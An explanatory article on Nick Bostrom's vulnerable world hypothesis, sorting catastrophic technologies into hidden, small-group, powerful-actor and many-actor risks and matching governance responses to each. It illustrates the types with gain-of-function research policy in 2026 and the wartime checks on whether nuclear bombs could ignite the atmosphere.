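# Types of catastrophic technological vulnerability and the governance responses that fit each

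## What makes a technology a threat to civilization

A catastrophic technological vulnerability exists when a technology, once people have it, makes the ruin of civilization likely unless societies change how they govern themselves. The danger comes from human invention, unlike other global catastrophic risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar example, and engineered pathogens are also widely feared. Researchers study what kinds of dangerous technology could exist and which laws, agreements or protective measures could contain each kind. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such technologies into four types, according to who would cause the disaster and why.

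The computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals cause "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" without large facilities or rare materials. The astronomer Martin Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, imagined ordinary citizens with destructive power that once only the leaders of the nuclear superpowers had, and thought that one person's error might then cause a catastrophe.

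### The urn of inventions and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some gray ones and so far no black ones, which he credits to luck rather than care. He knows of no civilization destroyed by its own inventions, though he grants that European ocean-going ships and weapons were close to a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. "Technology" here includes scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and ideologies, so a black ball need not be a device.

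"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" illustrates how a technology could threaten civilization by changing one fact in the history of nuclear weapons. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on this reaction turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Suppose instead that it had needed a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement.

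In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard cannot keep his discovery secret. To persuade colleagues to stop publishing he must tell them why, which spreads the knowledge, and few will listen if he withholds the reason. He might persuade President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outright, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery on their own. Once the method is known, governments can only try to restrict the ingredients. They could not control metal. They could close glassworks and seize batteries, but shards and hidden stocks would remain, and meanwhile nihilists, extortionists and curious people would be blowing up cities. In the better of Bostrom's two endings, people live without glass or electricity, under constant police raids and on-the-spot executions. In the worse one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear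 weapons until nobody can assemble a bomb any longer, though the survivors still remember the method.

The story is counterfactual, but it was not obvious in advance that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the scientist Michael Nielsen calculates that a kilotonne of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules. That much electricity costs on the order of $50,000 at about 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of the fissile material, not the energy, and physicists learned how large an obstacle the material was only by investigating.

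Nielsen also describes a planet on which a black ball would exist under the actual laws of chemistry. Its air is carbon dioxide, and grains of magnesium with a thin coat of oxide cover its surface like sand. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so the inhabitants would have no experience of fire and no reason to fear it until their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so a single blaze could plausibly spread across the planet. The example shows that such a recipe is possible, but it gives no basis for estimating how likely a similar one is on Earth.

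Bostrom concedes that the urn is a crude model of how invention works. If nobody could predict anything about a ball's colour before drawing it, trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones would make no sense. He therefore suggests that a ball's texture gives some clue to its colour, and that elastic bands connect balls so that drawing one pulls out others. He also makes the urn tubular, because some inventions must come before others (a society that still relies on flint tools does not have jets), and replaces the single hand with a scuffling crowd of prospectors.

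The astronomer Milan Ćirković finds these repairs inadequate. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he objects that the rest of the analysis still treats invention as essentially random. Engineers build new technologies out of related, established ones, so he thinks researchers could map the space of possible technologies, locate the black balls and avoid developing them. The obvious objection is that the space is far too complex to map. Ćirković answers that experts have often declared feasible things impossible. That is true, but as he admits, it does not show that this map can be drawn.

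Nielsen raises two further objections to treating invention as random draws from an urn. First, people seldom find new weapons by chance; better understanding directs their search. The fact that billions of years of natural accidents have not set off some catastrophic process is therefore weak evidence that a competent adversary could not. The second objection is more reassuring. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that the number of possible designs grows so fast that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long people explore. A black ball could therefore stay in the urn forever.

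### The vulnerable world hypothesis

That last possibility is a reason to prefer the exact form of the vulnerable world hypothesis to the informal one. Informally, the hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact version is that if technological development continues, people will sooner or later actually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This version sets no date, so a century without disaster would not refute it.

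The semi-anarchic default condition is a world much like the present one, with three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups on their territory to carry out illegal acts, particularly acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. There is no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or protect global commons, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
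3. Diverse motivations. Actors have the wide range of motives familiar among human beings. Many of them, people and states alike, largely pursue their own money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. These last are the "apocalyptic residual".

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the lack of any authority above states. Bostrom's term also covers a lack of control over individuals. States try to prevent murder, for example, but people still commit it. Societies survive this because one murderer can usually kill only a few people, but they might not survive if each could destroy a city. Ćirković warns against imagining the residual as a fixed list of people. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalize a significant fraction of it, but his main example is a character in a novel, so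 his proposal remains a conjecture.

Devastation means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom notes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less during the Great Depression and recovered most of the loss within a few years.

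Bostrom sets the bar for his vulnerable world hypothesis below human extinction, though he also sketches a variant about extinction and the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. He uses the lower bar because he is asking whether the results of staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it, which could involve intrusive surveillance or a powerful world authority. A catastrophe well short of extinction would be enough. People who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and people who value national sovereignty might give it up to avoid a nuclear holocaust. The lower bar also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy, so someone can accept it and still think extinction very unlikely.

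Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. He offers the hypothesis and the types of vulnerability as aids to thinking about humanity's situation. He counts the hypothesis as a reason in favour of surveillance and world government but gives no overall verdict on either.

Nielsen thinks it is probably better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He argues that the great powers of 1900 could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources, and by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors with far fewer resources. He bases these dates on judgement, not measurement. Still, the question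 of degree is easier for governments to work with, because they can reduce the danger without first settling whether a black ball exists.

### The four types

A hidden risk (Type-0) is a technology with an unnoticed danger that, by default, causes unintended devastation once the technology is discovered. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Published analyses put the chance of this at negligible, but an analysis can contain a mistake. Bostrom also requires that the disaster result from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate, meaning that even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead because they wrongly believed the benefits outweighed the harms.

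A small-group risk (Type-1) is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The bomb made from glass, metal and a battery is an example. Each bomb would ruin only one city, but hundreds of people would each set one off without coordinating. A technology that is harder to make can also qualify if a single use does more damage. For example, a pathogen that took five semi-skilled people a year to make would count if one release could kill billions.

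A powerful-actor risk (Type-2a) exists when technology enables powerful actors to devastate civilization and, in the default condition, they have incentives to do it. An example is "safe first strike", a hypothetical Cold War in which either superpower could find the other's missile submarines and destroy its nuclear forces in a single attack. Each side would then have a reason to attack first, if only for fear that the other was about to.

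A many-actor risk (Type-2b) arises when a great many actors have incentives to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one. Ordinary driving, industry and farming would then heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.

| Type | Who acts | How many must act | Does it take unusual motives? |
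|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden risk (Type-0) | Normally responsible users of a new technology | Possibly one | No, nobody wants the harm |
| Small-group risk (Type-1) | Individuals or small groups | From one to several hundred, each acting separately | Yes, a will to destroy at great cost to oneself |
| Powerful-actor risk (Type-2a) | States, perhaps a few other strong organizations | One or a handful | No, fear or the prospect of gain is enough |
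| Many-actor risk (Type-2b) | Ordinary people, firms and other small actors | A great many | No, money and convenience are enough |

Motive separates small-group risk from the other three types. Bostrom reasons that if only one in a million of the actors able to launch a nuclear strike would choose to, a handful of nuclear powers would be no great cause for alarm. If all of the world's roughly eight billion people had that ability, the same proportion would mean about 8,000 attackers. Global warming, by contrast, would continue even if nobody wanted to cause destruction, because it comes from people who want cheap power and a car. Some cases fit more than one type, such as a dangerous experiment that scientists rush because a rival might get there first.

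### Opening, closing and stabilization

Civilization can become vulnerable to a technology and later stop being vulnerable. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the vulnerability begins when somebody discovers an easy way to cause nuclear explosions. It ends if protective technology can keep the explosions from causing unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost, or if people lose the ability to produce them. Otherwise, it is permanent. Forgetting how to build the bombs might not be enough to end it, because existing bombs could outlast the knowledge.

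Societies can protect themselves from a dangerous technology without un-inventing it, and fire is a mild example. Anyone can buy matches, but building materials, alarms and fire codes limit the damage. Nielsen puts US spending on fire safety at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. Defending against a worse threat could cost far more, and Bostrom suspects that no adequate defence against nuclear explosions is possible.

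If a dangerous capability cannot be removed, the world can still be stabilized against it. The world is stable with respect to a vulnerability if it has left the default condition in a way that keeps that vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. The hypothesis therefore does not imply that civilization is doomed. Its warning applies only if technological development continues and the world does not sufficiently leave the default condition. Restricting technological development would remove the first condition, and better policing, stronger global governance or a change in people's motives could in principle remove the second. The right change depends on the danger. For example, a police force that could catch every lone bomber would not restrain two governments that are each tempted to strike first.

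Vulnerabilities can also appear faster than governments can respond to them. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory's article and a blogger's post about how to misuse it could, within hours or days, make it possible for small groups to cause mass destruction, while surveillance systems and international agreements take years to set up.

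## Deciding which type a technology belongs to

Bostrom defines his four types but gives no procedure for sorting a technology into one of them. His definitions imply four questions, though the wording and order here are an interpretation and not his own:

1. Would well-informed and coordinated actors still have gone ahead? If so, and if nobody intended the harm, the technology is a hidden risk (Type-0).
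2. Does causing the harm take unusual motives? If so, it is a small-group risk (Type-1).
3. Would an ordinary actor in that position have reason to do it? If so, it is a powerful-actor or a many-actor risk (Type-2a or Type-2b).
4. Is one act enough, or must many add up? If one act or a handful would do, it is a powerful-actor risk. If it takes a great many small ones, it is a many-actor risk.

The questions apply only to harm on the scale of civilizational devastation. A laboratory leak that kills a hundred people is too small to count as a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense.

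"Well-informed" here means informed by the checks that responsible people ordinarily make. It cannot mean perfect knowledge, because nobody would agree to run an experiment they knew would destroy the planet, so no case could be a hidden risk. "Coordinated" means that everybody with a say could have made a reliable agreement, so rivalry would not affect the decision. The question is whether they would then have agreed to proceed.

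The answer can be yes to both the question about unusual motives and the question about ordinary reasons. For example, a government might want a plague as a weapon, and a cult might want the same plague to end the world. The technology then poses two types of risk and needs a response to each. The answer to both questions can also be no. If careless people cause accidents with a technology whose dangers everyone knows, and gain nothing by their carelessness, the case fits none of the four definitions well.

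The number of acts needed to cause a catastrophe affects a technology's type only when the people acting have ordinary motives. The "easy nukes" scenario is a small-group risk, even though it takes hundreds of bombs, because each bomber would have to want to cause destruction.

### "Castle Bravissimo"

The hardest line to draw is between bad luck and rivalry, which Bostrom explores in a thought experiment called "Castle Bravissimo". Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. A later American test, Castle Bravo, exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had made a mistake. Bostrom imagines that the atmosphere could burn and that the physicists could have missed this as easily as the designers of Castle Bravo missed their error. The 1945 test would then have ended all life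 on Earth.

This looks like a hidden risk, since the physicists had checked and nobody wanted the result. But Bostrom then supposes that careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the matter. The leaders of the bomb project would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 per cent risk, so they might well have gone ahead with the test.

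The case for running the test depends heavily on the rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders thought a Nazi nuclear monopoly one tenth as bad as the end of all life. A 1 per cent chance of ending all life would then be as bad as a 10 per cent chance of the monopoly, so the test would seem worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the monopoly by more than 10 percentage points. If both sides could reliably agree to wait, the test would lose that benefit, and little else would justify the risk.

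Waiting unilaterally would also have achieved less than it seems. The 1 per cent reflects uncertainty about physics, not a separate risk for each bomb. If the atmosphere could burn, a German bomb would ignite it just as an American one would, so American restraint would have saved the world only if Germany also held back or failed to build a bomb.

With the 1 per cent estimate, the answers to the four questions make this a powerful-actor risk. An ordinary wartime leader had reason to proceed without any unusual motives, and one explosion was enough to cause the disaster. The harm is a risk externality, meaning a chance of disaster that one actor's choice imposes on everyone else. The case is not a pure hidden risk, because coordinated leaders would have waited. Bostrom treats the original story, which lacks the estimate, as ambiguous because it is unclear how much of the blame would have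 belonged to miscalculation and how much to the race.

Fear of a rival can give a country a reason to take a catastrophic risk even if the race is not real. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler and that this may have dampened Hitler's enthusiasm for the bomb. If so, the Americans in the story would have risked the planet to beat a rival who was already wary.

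Hidden risks that involve no rivalry may be rare. Even Bostrom's cleaner example, the physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter, involves some. He notes that officials who fund science may value intellectual curiosity more, relative to safety, than the public that pays for it, and that nations compete for prestige through high-energy physics.

### How a technology changes type

Bostrom remarks that Type-0 (hidden risk) could count as the limiting case of Type-1 (small-group risk). A Type-1 disaster requires at least one ill-intentioned person. A Type-0 disaster requires none, because normally responsible people can cause it by going ahead after ordinary scrutiny. Background checks on staff therefore cannot remove a Type-0 risk. Publicity also affects the two types very differently. A warning may be enough to make responsible scientists stop a dangerous experiment, but would-be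 attackers can learn from a warning that an easy weapon exists.

A technology's type depends on its setting. The definitions of small-group, powerful-actor and many-actor risk all refer to the semi-anarchic default condition, so the same device could threaten civilization under one political order and not under another. The type also depends on how much skill and how many resources the technology requires. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could build one bulky nuclear bomb of a few kilotonnes in a year. He thinks most cities might survive, so this might not be a civilizational vulnerability, although a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, would become much more dangerous. Civilization would clearly be vulnerable if anybody could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. He would therefore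 discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant makes nuclear weapons easier to acquire.

The same weapon can belong to a different type depending on how many people can make it. At Bostrom's illustrative rate of one willing attacker in a million, a group of 10,000 specialists who can make it has roughly a 1 per cent chance of including an attacker, while a group of ten million would include about ten. The real proportion would not stay constant, because people who want such a weapon may seek out the training, but the expected number of attackers would still rise as more people became able to make it.

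Governments have a reason to act early. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first need special equipment and expert knowledge, perhaps for several years. During that time, closer screening of the staff of a few laboratories could considerably reduce the risk, and governments could prepare for the technology to spread.

New knowledge can also change the type. Once somebody discovers a hidden risk, the problem ends if every user stops, but it becomes a powerful-actor or many-actor risk if some have reason to carry on. It may also become a small-group risk if the discovery shows how to cause the harm deliberately. The 1 per cent estimate had this effect in "Castle Bravissimo". The four questions are worth asking again whenever the price falls, somebody publishes a method or a competitor appears.

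### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research can fit several types at once. In this work, biologists give a virus or other microbe new properties, and some experiments make it spread more easily or kill more often. The research can help scientists prepare for natural outbreaks. It is uncertain whether anyone could make a pathogen that would devastate civilization, but if someone could, the disaster might come about in four ways.

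| How the disaster happens | What decides the type | Type | Rule it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A microbe turns out far more dangerous than careful reviewers expected, and it escapes | Coordinated actors would have gone ahead | Hidden risk | Containment |
| A hostile employee releases it, or a small group copies the method | The act takes unusual motives | Small-group risk | Vetting of staff |
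| A government builds it as a weapon because it fears a rival | An ordinary government has reason to, and one attack is enough | Powerful-actor risk | Treaty |
| Laboratories accept a known risk of escape to win funding and prestige | An ordinary laboratory has reason to | Powerful-actor or many-actor risk | Funding conditions |

An accident is a hidden risk only if the danger was not apparent beforehand. Laboratory leaks are "not uncommon", according to Homeland Security Newswire's summary of a history by Chris Baraniuk in the *BMJ*. A laboratory that knowingly creates a pandemic virus is therefore taking a known risk, whatever it intends. Containment through sealed rooms and safe procedures helps whether or not the staff understood the danger.

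In August 2026 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, proposed broader containment rules and gave the public until 19 October to comment. The existing guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace them with rules for all biohazards, including natural disease agents, toxins and prions, according to a comparison NIH (2026) published with the draft. Institutions would have to report confirmed or potential laboratory infections, any release that could endanger the community, and every incident in the two highest-security classes of laboratory. The rules would bind only institutions that NIH supports.

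A sealed room does little to stop a hostile employee who has a key. Access control has become more important since the anthrax attacks of 2001. US institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess the suitability of staff who will have access to them, and federal agencies vet the same people. Bostrom points out that countries do not coordinate their rules, so a malicious person can look for a country with laxer ones. He also notes that the checks focus on samples of microbes, although information and technology increasingly matter more. Someone can copy a published method without working at the laboratory, which is one reason for controls on orders of synthetic DNA. Bostrom would therefore have funders and ethics committees also ask whether the findings would lower the skill a bioterrorist needs.

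A government that wants the pathogen as a weapon would run the laboratory and choose the staff, so containment and vetting would not restrain it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Bostrom recommends strengthening the convention and maintaining the taboo on biological weapons.

Competition for grants and prestige is harder to classify. Suppose that 100 laboratories each run a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a catastrophic release. Each laboratory's own risk would be small, but the chance of at least one release in ten years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A single release would do the harm, as in a powerful-actor risk, but the disaster is likely because many laboratories take small risks, as in a many-actor risk. Bostrom's definitions do not settle which label fits, but the choice of rule hardly depends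 on the label, because a funder can change the incentives of all the laboratories it pays by refusing to fund research that carries this risk.

### The rules in late 2026

The United States has relied mainly on funding conditions. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to pause or review research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". According to a notice that the University of Maine circulated, NIH stopped funding such work if it took place in countries of concern or lacked adequate oversight, and suspended funding for the rest.

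A lasting policy followed on 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research on a biological agent if the work meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of these outcomes, and it must be capable of causing significant harm to society:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules
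- disrupting immunity or the effect of vaccines
- making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit ban on such research. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy applies to any agent and considers the likely consequences of the research. Research that could produce one of the outcomes covered by the policy may still be funded, but only after a single national review body has confirmed that it falls outside the ban.

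Researchers must first state in writing whether their own proposals meet the definition of dangerous research, so people competing for grants help decide whether their work is too dangerous to fund. If funded work later appears to meet the definition, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. To discourage false answers, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project is not dangerous each year. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

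The ban has large gaps. Institutions that take federal money must also report their privately funded work of this kind, but the policy strongly encourages, and does not require, institutions without federal money to adopt similar oversight. Purely computational work, such as designing a new agent with software, is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping all such research in the country would take new legislation. On 17 November the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described action on private funding as something for a working group to explore.

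Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance. It is unclear whether they met either deadline; the Jones Day summary mentions neither step. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and review system are in place.

Scientists disagree about the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, warns in 虎嗅网's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that it could prove either too lax or too strict in practice. The text supports his worry, because it prohibits dangerous research outright, yet a footnote to the definition calls for weighing the potential benefit for medical countermeasures against the harm. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage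 all infectious-disease research. Other specialists argue in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that limits on carefully regulated work could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. That risk is real, but its size depends on how agencies interpret the definition, which the July text does not settle.

Outside the United States, the policy works mainly through funding conditions. It forbids federal funding for life sciences research in countries of concern and requires a check on safety standards elsewhere. The administration also urged other governments to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. Those governments can decline, and a foreign laboratory with its own funds can ignore American grant conditions. When 虎嗅网 published its report in September, no government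 had passed a law against research on mirror organisms, even though they could in theory threaten all life on Earth.

### What goes wrong when the type is wrong

Misjudging a technology's type can lead to a response that does not work. For example, a funding ban cannot stop a weapons programme in another country, nor can a treaty between governments stop a technician with a grudge. The most tempting mistake is to treat a race as a hidden risk and ask one laboratory to be careful, which does not restrain its competitors.

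Suppose 20 laboratories could each run a dangerous experiment, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If one laboratory renounces the experiment, the chance falls only to about 86 per cent. Bostrom and others call a related problem the "unilateralist's curse". Even if all the laboratories mean well, their judgements differ, and the experiment happens as soon as the most optimistic of them decides it is safe. In a real race the result could be worse, because a rival may see one laboratory's withdrawal as a chance to get ahead.

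Bostrom thinks that one actor's caution may do little against a powerful-actor risk and almost nothing against a small-group or many-actor risk. Caution can help against a hidden risk, but only if less careful people do not soon get the same technology. Appeals for voluntary restraint are also weak when the person taking the risk gets the profit or prestige while everyone else shares the danger. In that case, laboratories need a rule that binds all of them, and if they are in different countries, their governments have to agree on it.

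It is a mistake to treat a small-group risk as a hidden one, because the usual remedy for a hidden risk is to study the danger and warn people about it. A detailed study of how a pathogen could become deadlier may give an attacker instructions. Treating a hidden risk as a small-group risk is also a mistake, because screening laboratory employees does not stop a loyal, well-trained one from carrying an infection home.

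Rules can also restrict work that poses little danger of any type. 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 projects still paused in the United States concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The pause has also stopped some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen.

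## Checking a technology for hidden risks

People can avoid a hidden risk (Type-0) only by looking for it before they first use the technology, because the first use may cause the disaster. Physicists checked the atomic bomb for such a risk in the 1940s, and later checked the large particle accelerators that began running after 1999. They seem to have reached the right answer both times, but it is less clear how confident they should have been.

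### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer led a small meeting of physicists at Berkeley, California, to work on bomb design. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber among them. They were considering what became the hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion heats a heavy form of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse and release more energy. Teller noticed that the heat would exceed anything the Earth had experienced and might also make nuclei in the surrounding air or water fuse. If each layer of fusing air heated the next enough to ignite it, the reaction would spread around the planet.

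Some of the group did not take the idea seriously, but Oppenheimer did, according to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022). Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Further calculations soon persuaded Teller and the others that the fire could not spread. Its spread had looked possible only because Teller had started with very pessimistic assumptions.

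Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the reasoning in a secret report of August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity. It is unclear how closely the report follows the calculations that came before the test. The physicists compared two rates:

- The gain is the energy that nitrogen nuclei release when they fuse. Nitrogen is the main ingredient of air and the likeliest to react.
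- The loss is the energy that hot electrons give off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby.

A fire can spread only where the gain exceeds the loss. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the gain, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react almost every time they collide. The loss was still larger at every temperature they considered, though at a little over 100 billion degrees it was only about 1.6 times the gain. But heating a large enough ball of air to that temperature would have taken roughly a thousand tonnes of fissile material or more, burned with perfect efficiency, and the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

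In *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, but they did not say it was impossible. In the closing lines, which Bostrom reproduces in a note, they called it "unreasonable to expect" the reaction to spread, but added that further work was "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way they had not analysed.

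Later work closed most of this gap. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a fire. Even if seawater held twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as it does, igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, but the way they checked was flawed. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so the calculation got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. Ord adds that the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which could have biased their judgement, and that a few people in one country decided for everybody whether the check was thorough enough.

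### The error in Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, American weapons designers made a serious mistake in a similar calculation. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. According to Bostrom, the designers had predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, while Ord gives the prediction as 5. The bomb released 15 megatons, almost twice the top of Bostrom's range.

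The fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The designers assumed that only lithium-6 would add to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed more energy than lithium-6. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

Castle Bravo's designers knew the stakes and had experience with fusion that nobody had in 1942. Ord argues that a check on whether something could end the world should have less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error, and that Castle Bravo makes it hard to believe the wartime physicists were that reliable. The comparison is limited, however, because the bomb's designers were making a best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to make their estimate of the danger as high as they could.

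But pessimistic assumptions protect only against wrong values for the processes a calculation includes, not against leaving a process out. The designers of Castle Bravo left out the contribution of lithium-7, and their range of 4 to 8 megatons described the uncertainty inside their model but didn't include the chance that the model was wrong. The "less simple" kind of burning in the 1946 report would have been the same sort of omission.

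Scientists can also disagree about which assumption is the cautious one. When Leo Szilard tried to keep the chain reaction secret, Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility that the reaction would work, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would work and take precautions. Ord observes that a conservative assumption in ordinary science avoids dramatic claims, while in safety work it makes the estimated danger larger. A reviewer who reads "conservative" in a safety report therefore needs to check which meaning is intended.

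### Allowing for a flawed argument

Castle Bravo illustrates a general problem with very small estimates of risk. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Anyone who wants the actual probability has to allow for a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(the argument is sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(the argument is flawed)

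Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. The reader also thinks disaster unlikely even if there is a flaw, and puts that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The sum is then:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001

The risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. For a disaster that would kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 8,000. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a lower estimate would hardly reduce it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for an accelerator disaster. Replacing one in a billion with that number in the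 formula would still give a total of one in a million.

The result depends on how often careful arguments contain serious flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They regard this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are not bad or conspicuous enough to require retraction. They also cite hospital studies that imply dose errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though the sums are simple and staff have strong reasons to get them right. Physicists who write safety reports have more time and probably make fewer errors per step, but they perform many more steps.

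A safety argument can fail at three levels, and each calls for a different check:

- The theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin calculated from its loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew that radioactive decay produces heat.
- The theory may be adequate but the model built on it too narrow, as in Castle Bravo.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

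Checking the arithmetic again would have caught only the last of these.

If a risk estimate is somewhere in the middle of the range, an unknown flaw could make the true risk either smaller or larger. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher, so allowing for error pushes the total up. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. No plausible mechanism connects the pencil with the disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal and the two risks cancel out.

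The paper also applies the formula to its own argument. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and that readers should take safety reports at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right still raises the risk in the example to about one in ten million, a hundred times what the report stated.

The least reliable number in the formula is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, because nobody has a good way to estimate it. A mistake in an argument that something is safe does not show that it is dangerous, so 1 in 1,000 could be far too high. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where more work would help than for estimating the risk.

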